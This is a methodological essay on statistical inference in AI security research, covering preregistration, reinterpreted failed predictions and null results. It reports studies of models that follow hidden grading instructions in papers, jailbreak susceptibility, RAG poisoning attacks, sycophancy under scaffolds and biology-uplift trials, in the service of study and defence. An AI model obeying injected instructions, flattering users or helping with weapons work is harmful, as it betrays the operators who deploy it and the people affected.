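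Harmless questions produced a map about as useful as one from a typical category of harmful questions, so it seems possible to define a phenotype without attacking the model. One of the judges searched for stock refusal phrases, the method that failed badly in Maiorano's experiment, but here its success rates correlated well with those of a language-model judge (0.86).

This evidence still doesn't support a claim about a change, because a phenotype can predict how often attacks succeed without predicting how much a change will affect that rate. In HARP-2, the inflammatory group predicted deaths very well, but its effect on the response to simvastatin remained uncertain. A second finding by Helm and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns how models respond to a change. They gave each model a defence tuned on another model. Defences tuned on a neighbour on the map worked slightly better,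 by 4.1% (p = 0.004), than those tuned on a model from the same provider.

A simpler phenotype, such as refusal rate, may not work. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often 21 models refused harmless requests with how often they complied with harmful ones. The correlation was −0.03 (p = 0.89), and the paper concludes that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 21 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.46 to +0.41. Still, we can't assume that models that refuse often are a natural type in security. The full content of a model's answers, which Helm and colleagues used, contains much more information than its refusal rate.

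### Two models are not two types

If the first case came from one model of each type, the *z* of 3.8 shows only that those two models respond differently. To conclude that the types differ, the researcher has to show that models of the same type respond more like each other than like models of the other type.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much models can differ. A scaffold is software that wraps a model and restructures the tasks it receives. Gringras tested six models with three scaffolds and without one. One outcome was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Averaged over the six models, every scaffold reduced sycophancy slightly, by 2.1 to 2.5 points.

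Under a scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a task between several calls to the model, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on Llama 4. The interaction between model and scaffold had a p-value below 10⁻⁴². The less sycophantic model got worse and the more sycophantic one got better, but regression to the mean would explain only a few points of these shifts, because the sycophancy tests had 12,000 observations, or about 500 for each combination of model and scaffold.

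Pooling hid this, and even a proper equivalence test on the pooled data could not have revealed it. In a separate comparison pooled over models and benchmarks, one scaffold met the registered equivalence margin of ±2 points. A first-person account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, warns that this aggregate equivalence is misleading.

Three of the account's five registered predictions about direction also failed. Scaffolds with several agents were expected to make models refuse more harmless requests, but models refused fewer. Scores on a truthfulness test were expected to stay the same, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.5 points. Safety was expected to decline smoothly as scaffolds became more complex, but it dropped in a single step. The account reports all three as failures, although it would have been easy to find, for each prediction, a model where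 it held and call the result "model-dependent".

Gringras concludes that developers should test each model in each configuration, and the data support this. But six models are too few to show, for example, that the least sycophantic models are the ones that map-reduce harms.

The same account shows that the sorting itself can be unreliable. If the study had used keyword searches to classify refusals, it would have counted long, polite refusals as partial compliance, and five findings would have been either spurious or reversed. A researcher who sorted models into "outright refusers" and "partial compliers" this way might only be separating terse models from wordy ones.

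The same problem appears in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model reads. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School study, reports about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers, some of which contained hidden instructions to award full marks. The instructions raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points across the three frontier model families. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed. The effect exceeded 10 points on Gemini 3 Pro in some conditions with longer papers, and it averaged nearly 20 points on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

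"Frontier models resist simple injections" is a fair description of most of the frontier models tested, but not all, as Wanjura and colleagues clearly state. They also advise caution with smaller models, which is a sensible precaution, but they tested only one, GPT-4o mini. It might be typical of small models or unusually weak, and we could not find out which by running thousands more trials on it.

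### Why more trials do not help

Some of the variation between models has nothing to do with their type. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 small models, each with one billion parameters, on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Pretraining, the main stage of training, used 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of the data. Each of the resulting 75 models then went through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time.

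They then measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models trained on the same data were only slightly more alike in which prompts broke them than models that shared nothing. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run with the same data in only 27% of pairs. How often a model broke depended more on the data, which accounted for roughly 49% of the variation, with an interval from 12% to 70%. By that estimate, about half the variation remained among models trained on identical data. Larger models might be more consistent, though the pattern held at all three of the small sizes tested.

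So one model cannot stand for a type, even when the type is as narrow as "trained on exactly this data". A little algebra shows why more trials can't fix this. Suppose the effect of a change varies between models of the same type with a standard deviation of *τ*. With *k* models per type and *m* trials per arm on each model, the standard error of the difference between two types is

√[2(*τ*²/*k* + *v*/(*k* × *m*))]

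where *v* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two arms. More trials shrink only the second term. The table assumes that *τ* is 10 points and that success rates are 10% and 25%. A *τ* of 10 isn't extreme, given that Gringras's effects under map-reduce spanned more than 35 points across six models.

| Models per type | Trials per arm on each model | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 16.0 points |
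| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 400 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 4.5 points |

Spreading 400 trials over twenty models gives a more precise answer about types than running 40,000 trials on two. Repeating trials on the same two models has the same problem as running ten prompts ten times each, because the repeats don't add new models or prompts. With only one model per type, the researcher also can't estimate *τ*, the variation between models of the same type, so the true uncertainty is unknown.

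If a researcher calculates one effect per model and ranks the models by effect, an exact test needs at least four models of each type to reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many trials each model has. With three of each type, as with the three runs per arm in Moutesidis's pilot, chance alone separates the types completely one time in ten, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four of each type, there are 70 ways to arrange the types in the ranking, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.029.

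The models within each type also have to be distinct. Evidence from Chang and colleagues suggests that two versions of one base model with separate safety training break on almost the same prompts, so counting both as independent members of a type would overstate the sample size.

### Registering a claim about types

Suppose the researcher in the invented experiment suspects that the change mainly weakens models that partly comply. The original registration covers only one model, so this claim needs a new registration with the same attack, settings and judge.

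| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sorting | 100 openly harmful requests, without hidden commands, put to each unchanged model |
| Outright refusers | Models that refuse at least 80 of the requests and give no help |
| Partial compliers | Models that give some help but not a full answer on at least 30 |
| Models | Ten of each type, no two built on the same base model; all others are left out |
| Trials | 100 web pages per arm on each model |
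| Prediction | The rise in attack success is at least 15 points larger for partial compliers. |
| Analysis | One effect per model, and a 95% interval for the difference between the two average effects |
| Verdict | The four-step rule, applied to that difference |
| Replication | The same test on models released after the freeze |

If effects vary by about 10 points between models of the same type, this design has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. The researcher sorts the models before running any attacks, so luck in the attack trials can't affect which group a model is in. A confirmed result would justify the label "phenotype-conditional", and replication on later models would show whether the types still predict the effect after developers change their training methods.

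A researcher who notices a difference between model types only after a prediction has failed can still report it as exploratory and register it as a prediction to test on new models, but the original prediction still counts as failed.

Often there won't be ten suitable models of each type, especially if the claim is about frontier models, which only a few companies make. The researcher can then make claims about named models instead of types. To show that the change makes one model easier to attack and another harder, the researcher needs enough trials on both models and an interaction test between them. Operators who use one of those models also need to know how the change affects that particular model.

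## How do failed predictions get reinterpreted, and what prevents it?

Splitting the models into types is only one way to reinterpret a failed prediction as a success. In the invented experiment, the attack succeeded 10 times in 100 on the unchanged model and 12 times in 100 on the changed one, which refutes the claim of a 15-point rise. A researcher who still believes the claim can defend it in at least six ways, most of which don't involve changing the models' replies.

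### Six ways to rescue the claim

The counts in this table give the unchanged model first.

| Route | What the researcher does | What the write-up can now report |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the outcome | Counts replies that reveal any part of the email address, such as its domain | 14 against 30 in 100, interval +5 to +27: "confirmed" |
| Moving the threshold | Lowers the smallest effect of interest from 15 points to 10 | The same interval of −7 to +11: "inconclusive" |
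| Changing the judge | Switches to a judge that also counts replies that only discuss the hidden command | 13 against 27 in 100, interval +3 to +25: "confirmed" |
| Dropping models | In a version with five models and a total of 50 against 60 in 500, leaves out three models as outdated | 20 against 42 in 200, interval +4 to +18: "confirmed" |
| Narrowing the hypothesis | Looks only at the 50 longest web pages in each arm | 3 against 10 in 50, interval from just above 0 to +28: "confirmed" |
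| Presenting a later idea as the original one | Writes the introduction as if the prediction had always been about long pages | The same figures, with no failed prediction to explain |

The researcher can give a respectable reason for each of these steps, but would not have looked for one if the attack had succeeded 30 times. Part of an address may be enough to identify a user, and a 10-point rise would worry many operators. In the five-model case, the three models the researcher drops had 30 successes before the change and 18 after it, so excluding them removes the evidence against the claim.

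Swapping the pre-registered outcome for a different one is especially easy in model experiments because the logs contain many other measures. Each one researchers test adds a chance of a false positive.

The last route is the hardest to detect because it removes the failed prediction from the write-up. Kerr (1998) named it *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and lists the loss of information about what did not work among its harms. An operator who reads the long-pages version learns that the change may be dangerous on long pages, but not that the researcher expected a general rise and failed to find one.

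This can happen without bad intentions, and even when the researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that false positives also depend on which tests a researcher would have run if the data had come out differently. Suppose the researcher reads the replies, notices the rise on long pages and tests only that. If the rise had been on short pages, the researcher would have tested those instead, and could have explained the result just as easily by saying that a hidden command makes up more of a short page.

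Splitting the pages in half by page length, language, topic or the position of the command gives eight possible tests, one for each half. If the change does nothing, the chance that at least one half shows a significant rise can be as high as 18%, even though the researcher ran only one test and honestly reports that. A registration exposes the problem only if someone compares it with the write-up.

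### When is a revision legitimate?

A ban on all changes to a preregistered plan would force researchers to report results from a judge they know is broken. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate from a Preregistration*, argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe and can also make the conclusion more valid. The reasons Lakens considers for deviating are unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis, which is a background assumption the test relies on.

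In the invented experiment, a server failure that delays half the trials by a day probably doesn't affect the test's severity. Raising the number of trials from 100 to 300 per arm makes the test more severe if nobody has seen the counts. If the true rise is 8 points, the larger experiment will refute the 15-point claim roughly 70% of the time, and the original about a third of the time. But if the researcher decides to add the trials after seeing an unwelcome result, the test becomes less severe, because the researcher would have stopped at a welcome one.

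Some deviations from the registered plan make a test more valid but less severe. If the registered judge misses disguised addresses, a better judge will measure the attack more accurately, but a researcher who already knows the counts can choose the replacement that gives the preferred answer. The test keeps much of its severity if every reply in both arms is relabeled by people who don't know which arm it came from. The researcher should then report both the original and the new verdicts, so that readers can see whether changing the judge changed the conclusion.

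In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test for revisions to the hypothesis itself. Scientists can always protect a theory from a failed prediction by changing one of its auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos accepted this, but he called a series of revisions progressive only if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be right. He called it degenerating if it only explains away failures. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet instead of giving up the theory. This revision predicted where the planet would be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune by looking there.

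"The change weakens the model, except on short pages" predicts nothing beyond the data that suggested it. An explanation for the exception can make predictions that a new experiment could prove wrong. For example, if the changed model loses track of its safety instructions as a text gets longer, then padding the short pages with harmless text should help the attack more on the changed model than on the unchanged one, and repeating the instructions at the end of the page should remove that difference.

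Lakatos set no deadline for new predictions to succeed, so a researcher can keep promising that they eventually will. The remedy is to continue treating the original claim as refuted and register the revised one separately, as with a difference between model types that someone notices after a failure.

The long-pages claim may still be true, since the changed model's behaviour doesn't depend on when the researcher thought of the idea. But the researcher chose the claim because it agreed with the data, so it hasn't faced a test it could have failed. Suppose one in ten of the patterns a researcher might notice is a real 15-point rise from a 10% starting rate. An experiment with 50 trials per arm will find a significant result for about half of the real patterns and 2.5% of the others, so nearly 70% of the significant patterns will be real. If only one in fifty is real, the share falls to about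 29%. We don't know which figure applies, because nobody counted the patterns the researcher could have noticed.

Even true patterns will tend to look too large when they reach significance. At this sample size, a true 15-point rise is significant only if the observed rise happens to be at least 15 points, so the significant results will average about 21 points. A researcher who plans the follow-up around the observed rise will therefore tend to run too few trials.

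### Repairing a broken protocol

The plan for a model experiment includes a program, and programs have bugs. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes three registered studies in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. Each study needed one main repair, and the paper sorts the faults into three classes.

| Class | Fault | Discovery | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
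| Environmental | The program crashed when a test case had no feasible schedule. | After 37 pairs of cases | Draw another case, as the plan already required |
| Feasibility | Twenty workers needed at least 3 units of pay each, but the budget was 50. | In a trial run, before data collection | Raise the budget to 100 |
| Correctness | Scoring one method altered the data for the next, so all methods got identical scores. | While debugging, before data collection | Score every method on a fresh copy |

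Two of these faults would have produced a false null result. With a budget of 50, no proposal could have passed, and readers might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes. The scoring fault would have made every method look equally good, and since nothing crashed, there would have been no warning.

When a researcher makes a repair after data exist, Chen and colleagues require them to publish a check that readers can rerun, not just state that the repair left the data unaffected. For the crash, they confirmed that the test case in each of the 37 finished pairs had a feasible schedule, and released the inputs and the code. They prohibit any change to the criteria, thresholds or scoring after data collection. They suspect that no such check could make data usable after a scoring fault, because the measurements themselves would be wrong, but none of their three cases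 tested this.

The prohibition seems about right for model experiments, though it would be hard to accept in a trial with patients, who can't easily take part again. A researcher testing models can usually discard the data and start over, as Yin did after finding that a defence had kept old approvals. If the researcher in the invented experiment discovers after the count that the judge misses disguised addresses, the cleanest solution is to fix the judge, register the fix and run 200 new trials.

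The evidence for this scheme is thin. All three cases come from one research programme, and the people who made the repairs also classified them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the new parameter values by judgement. A budget of 60 would have been barely feasible and one of 500 very generous, and the choice could affect how well the model appears to do.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a thesis on a larger study, contains a similar record. The study tested attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations from a collection of documents, some planted by the attacker. The thesis lists ten hypotheses registered on 4 October 2026 and 16 dated amendments, appended without changing the original text. One amendment was withdrawn by another less than a day later.

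According to the thesis, every amendment came before the run it affected. This prevents researchers from adjusting a test to fit its own result, but they can still use earlier results to change later tests. For example, the main test of the defence took place on 18 October, and on 21 October two amendments changed and then restored the rule for when the defence withholds an answer. The thesis treats the 18 October batch as the main result and reports the later, corrected batches beside it, so the amendments can't quietly replace an unwelcome result.

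One registered prediction clearly failed. LightRAG, the system under attack, draws on text passages and on a graph of relations between the things they mention. The prediction was that attacking the graph would succeed more often than attacking the text, but the graph attack succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, compared with 33 for the text attack. The thesis reports the hypothesis as unsupported.

There were two obvious ways to reinterpret this result. One was to claim the opposite, that text attacks are stronger, but the p-value of 0.031 is above the corrected threshold of 0.0071. The other was to limit the claim to questions whose targeted entity, such as hot water, also appears in another target, because the graph attack was supposed to exploit shared entities. The graph attack trailed by 3.3 points on those questions and by 8.4 points on the rest. That difference is in the hoped-for direction,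 but its interval runs from −9 to +19 points, and He leaves the question open.

The thesis also replaced a criterion that had failed. The original criterion required a language-model judge to give identical replies when it scored the same answer twice. In a small trial, one reply differed by a synonym, although the score was the same. The new criterion, set before the full run, required at least 90% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts to agree across 60 answers. The thesis calls this stricter, but that is only partly true, because the new criterion covers many more answers but tolerates disagreements that the old one didn't. The change was still sensible, since the study used the judge's verdicts, not its wording.

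Even in such a careful record, one hypothesis seems to have changed direction. The thesis's main text gives the prediction that wrong answers will sound less confident than right ones, and reports it as unsupported. The appendix of registered claims gives nearly the opposite prediction, that poisoned answers will be no less confident than correct answers from the clean system and that confidence will become a worse guide to accuracy.

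The data fit the appendix version of the hypothesis better. The registered runs had not collected the confidence ratings needed to test that version, so the thesis first measured assertive wording and collected ratings in a later batch. In that batch, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.104 to 0.309 under attack. The mismatch between the two versions makes the study look less successful than it was, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to rescue the prediction. But the same data count as a failed prediction under the main text's wording and would count as a largely successful one under the appendix's. Copying each hypothesis word for word from the registration into the results would prevent this mismatch.

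### A failed check that became a finding

Records this detailed are unusual in the field. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models in security research, published in 2023 and 2024, for nine pitfalls, such as failing to identify the exact model or ignoring how much the results depend on the prompt. Every paper had at least one, and the papers explicitly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. The survey can't show how many papers reinterpreted a failed prediction. But if a paper doesn't identify its model and prompts, readers can't tell whether the researchers changed them after a disappointing result.

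Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, discloses much more, so the study is a good test of what disclosure can achieve. Each simulation put ten agents, all running on the same language model, through 15 rounds of a scripted story about coercion in a residential facility. Some or all of the agents received an instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. With Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English but raised it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

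A fourth, pre-registered study tested whether the pattern held for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. This test makes sense only if the instruction affects the models, so Fukui checked whether agents with the instruction used protective language more than 1.2 times as often as agents without it. Both models passed this check in a pilot but failed it in both languages in the main experiment, with ratios between 0.74 and 1.17.

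Under a validity gate like those in the invented registration, this study would have ended without a verdict. Fukui kept all the data and treated the failure as a finding, reasoning that the models had received the instruction but responded to it differently. The paper then sorts the three models into types that resemble patients in offender treatment. It describes Llama as complying on the surface but having inner conflicts, GPT-4o-mini as completely assimilated, and Qwen as talking to itself at length without benefit.

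Fukui acknowledges that the instruction may not have influenced the two new models at all, and describes the typology as "hypothesis-generating". Readers can therefore give the typology little weight, or use the public conversation logs and analysis code to look for a better explanation. Without this disclosure, they would have assumed that the instruction worked as intended and treated the three types as an established result.

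Disclosure can't settle which explanation is right. If the instruction did nothing, the types only describe how three models talk in this story. The pilot had only three runs per condition, so both models may have passed the check by luck. Another Qwen model was excluded in the pilot for failing the same check, yet the later failure of these two models was treated as a discovery. But the instruction did lower the index of harmful behaviour for GPT-4o-mini in English (p = 0.012), so it probably had some effect there.

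The typology is also too flexible. Agents sometimes wrote out private thoughts. Fukui reads these thoughts as a sign of conflict in Llama, their near absence in GPT-4o-mini as a sign that any conflict has become invisible, and their abundance in Qwen as processing that achieves nothing. Almost any amount seems compatible with the theory. The typology has not yet predicted anything new, so it has not passed Lakatos's test.

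A new study could test the typology. Fukui would have to define the types numerically, use an instruction that reliably passes the check, and predict the behaviour of several models not used to form the types. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrote almost no private thoughts in Japanese and refused 9.6% of the time at an early moment of coercion, compared with 74.3% for Llama. If the typology is right, other models that write few private thoughts should also seldom refuse.

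The same study found no significant backfire in Japanese for either new model, and Fukui concludes that the effect is specific to Llama. With ten runs per condition, that conclusion is too strong. The interval for Qwen extends from −1.10 to +0.68 standard deviations, so Qwen could still have a backfire nearly as large as the +0.77 estimated for Llama.

Disclosure also helps only the readers who reach it. The abstract refers to "four preregistered studies", but according to the methods section, the first study was exploratory. Its four hypotheses, suggested by a pilot, all failed, and the reversal between languages was unexpected. The reversal may be real, but people who read only the abstract will think Fukui predicted it.

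### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol to prevent p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, written precisely enough for an outsider to apply. The confirmatory experiment uses the first qualifying model released after the registration. The researcher couldn't have tuned the procedure to that model because it hadn't been released yet.

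They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were publicly available, as written by a human or by AI. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, with each day equally likely to be the lower one. Eleven configurations varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if models using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

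Across 20 models in order of release, a configuration that had manipulated one model failed to manipulate the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%, Wilson interval 54% to 88%) and in 32 of 44 cases for the diaries (72.7%, 58% to 84%). The intervals treat the cases as independent, although many involve the same model and all those within a task use the same 100 items. When the manipulator registered the most extreme configuration, or the one that had worked most often so far, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of the attempts.

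Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had manipulated the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier figures, but the Wilson interval for that failure rate is 49% to 97%, and all seven cases compare the same two models.

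Much of the protection seen with the diaries may come from collecting new answers. A model answering by coin toss would choose the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. A manipulation would then fail to recur in 69% of new attempts, close to the observed 72.7%, even if the next model were no different from the last. The 53% threshold was also low, since a one-sided test on 100 answers becomes significant at 59%, and only two of the recorded rates reached that level.

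New answers are still valuable, but an old model may give mostly the same answers when it gets the same items at temperature zero. The next model provides new ones, after a median wait of about ten days in this study. The protocol also doesn't seem to suppress real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day had fewer calories more often, the next model detected the effect again about as often as the original model did.

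Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would give less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher who is free to search needs only one. The protocol also does not stop someone from privately registering many configurations and reporting the one that works, although some registries flag near-duplicates or make every plan public after a set period. The evidence so far comes from two yes-or-no tasks, neither about security.

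The protocol has a more basic limit in security research, where the question is often about one particular model. An operator who wants to know whether a change weakened assistant-2026-09-15 learns little from another company's next release. The protocol works better for claims about many models and for revised claims like the one about long pages, which the researcher could register for the next version of the assistant that includes the change. If that prediction fails, either the original pattern was a fluke or the new version behaves differently, so the researcher should also test the original two models on new pages.

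## How far should a null result change a security decision?

An operator still has to decide whether to release the changed model after an inconclusive experiment. The result alone can't settle that, because the decision also depends on how likely a real weakness still is and how much harm missing one would cause.

### From a null result to a probability

Suppose that before the experiment, the operator thinks it equally likely that the change adds 15 points to the attack's success rate and that it does nothing. If the change does nothing, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will give a null result 95% of the time. If the rise is real, a test with 30% power (the chance of detecting it) will miss it 70% of the time. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into the probability that the rise is real, given a null result:

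(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

If the experiment has a 70% chance of missing a real effect (30% power), a null result lowers the probability that the hypothesis is true only from 50% to 42%. With 90% power, the chance of missing a real effect drops to 10%, and a null result lowers the probability from 50% to 10%.

| Probability of the rise beforehand | After a null result with 30% power | After a null result with 90% power |
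|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 10% |
| 90% | 87% | 49% |

A null result multiplies the prior odds of a real effect by (1 − power) ÷ 0.95. The multiplier is 0.74 for the weak test and 0.11 for the strong one. Because it doesn't depend on the prior odds, people who disagree before the experiment can agree on the multiplier and still disagree afterwards. Someone who was 90% sure of the weakness should still be about 49% sure after a null result from the strong test.

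Doubts about whether the experiment worked also weaken a null result. If there is a 20% chance that the hidden command never reached the model, the strong test misses a real rise 27% of the time instead of 10%. Starting from even odds, there is then still a 22% chance of a real rise after a null result. If a validity gate rules out the fault, that chance falls back to 10%.

### Bayes factors

That calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant, so it ignores most of the data. With 100 trials per arm, 10 successes versus 12 and 10 versus 19 are both null results, but they are very different evidence about a 15-point rise. A Bayes factor uses the counts themselves, dividing their probability under one hypothesis by their probability under another.

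To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose earlier work has established that the attack succeeds 10% of the time on the unchanged model. The two hypotheses then give the changed model a true rate of 10% or 25%. For 12 successes in 100, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

(0.10 ÷ 0.25)¹² × (0.90 ÷ 0.75)⁸⁸ ≈ 156

With 3 successes in 20, the data favour no change over a 15-point rise by only 1.4 to 1, so the small experiment provides almost no evidence either way. With 19 in 100, the data favour the rise by 14 to 1, although the difference is not significant. If the unchanged model's rate must also be estimated from the experiment, the two 100-trial ratios fall to roughly 50 and 2.5, but they still favour opposite hypotheses.

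*Bayesian t tests for accepting and rejecting the null hypothesis* (Rouder et al., 2009) recommends Bayes factors because an ordinary significance test can't express support for the null hypothesis. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) sorts null results with them. By a common convention, a factor above 3 is worthwhile evidence for one hypothesis, a factor below 1/3 is for the other, and anything in between means the data are too insensitive to tell. These three outcomes are similar to the interval rule's refuted, confirmed and inconclusive.

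The main objection is that the answer depends on a prior, here the assumed size of the effect if it exists. "Exactly 15 points" is an unusually specific assumption. A researcher could instead spread the probability evenly over a range of possible rises, and the same 12 successes in 100 would then give these results.

| If there is an effect, the rise is | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| anywhere from 0 to 10 points | 1.3 |
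| anywhere from 0 to 30 points | 3.8 |
| anywhere from 0 to 90 points | 11 |

"No effect" looks better when the alternative hypothesis is vaguer, because a vague hypothesis puts most of its probability on rises that the data exclude. A defender who wants a reassuring number could therefore choose the widest range of possible rises. Rouder and colleagues offer a default prior to remove that choice, while Dienes wants the prior to reflect what the theory under test predicts. Dienes's approach seems better for attacks, because a default from psychology has no connection with the rise that would worry an operator. However, the researcher has to register the prior.

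A Bayes factor also compares only the hypotheses it is given. In the experiment with 1,000 successes against 1,200, each out of 10,000, it favours "no effect" over "15 points" by a factor of about 10²¹⁹, although the change almost certainly does have an effect, of about 2 points. The interval shows this effect, so it is the better basis for the verdict. The Bayes factor is a guide to how far someone with a stated prior should change their mind.

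### Can failed attacks support a claim of security?

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft security researcher Cormac Herley argued that although one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no number of failed attacks shows that it is secure, because the next one may succeed. His argument is a reason to doubt that null results can ever reassure anyone.

He also concluded that no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary. When a system survives without the defence, its advocates can answer that the right attacker hasn't come along yet. New attacks give reasons to add defences, but nothing gives a reason to remove one, so defences accumulate, and nobody has a systematic way to rank them.

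The argument holds for an unlimited claim such as "this model is secure", but not for a claim that names an attack, a model and a rate, such as "this attack succeeds on this model in fewer than 1% of trials". Twenty successes in 1,000 trials would refute that claim, because the Wilson interval starts at 1.3%. One success in 1,000 would support it, because the interval's upper limit is 0.56%. A single success is therefore compatible with the claim, and a long run of failures is evidence for it.

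Bounded claims can also give a reason to remove a defence. A researcher could register the claim that switching off a keyword filter raises the success rate of a particular attack by at least 5 percentage points. If the upper end of the interval is 2 points, the case for keeping the filter against that attack is much weaker. Advocates of the filter can still argue that it helps against another attack, which would be a new, testable claim.

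The bounded claim covers less than the operator wants to know, though. Even at a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If a single success would be a disaster, the registered claim should be about the attacker's whole campaign. The failures of a weak attack also provide little evidence about how a stronger one would perform.

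### Novices in a biology laboratory

A null result on a much larger scale comes from research on misuse, where the fear is that language models help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

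Of these, 76 could use the internet with all language models blocked, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the random assignment. The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received only goals and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each came from.

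The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The team made two late changes to its registered plan. It replaced a test that relies on a large-sample approximation with Fisher's exact test, because successes were so rare. After the sessions ended, it also lowered the required yield in the virus task to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach the original. The team made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm, so neither could have been chosen to favour one arm.

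The team designed the trial to have 90% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 21.6 points. Newcombe's interval for the actual difference runs from −10 to +7 points. That would refute a claim that the rate rises by at least 21.6 points, or even by at least 15. But from a starting rate of 6.6%, a rise of 6 or 7 points would about double the number of novices who succeed, and the trial can't exclude that.

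Hong and colleagues calculated power for smaller effects from the success rate in the internet arm, which avoids the circularity of using the observed effect to calculate "observed power". They had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, to roughly 17%. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at even odds between a doubling and no effect should still think the doubling 40% probable after the null result. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%.

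The other results mostly favour the language models, but they are weaker evidence. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant (p = 0.025), though the team did not correct for testing several tasks. A Bayesian analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold benefit from the models on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one, because the interval includes no benefit and the analysis was post hoc. It also assumes that results on easier tasks, such as using a pipette, are informative about the harder ones.

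### One trial, several readings

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect and puts the benefit between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the same pooled model, but applies to completing the core tasks, not to a typical task. The account calls for a "nuanced interpretation", but it would be more exact to say that the trial refuted a large effect and was inconclusive about a modest one. The trial found no significant differences in the effect by reasoning ability or by experience with biology or language models.

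Forecasters had expected language models to help more than they did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without language models and 27% with them. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

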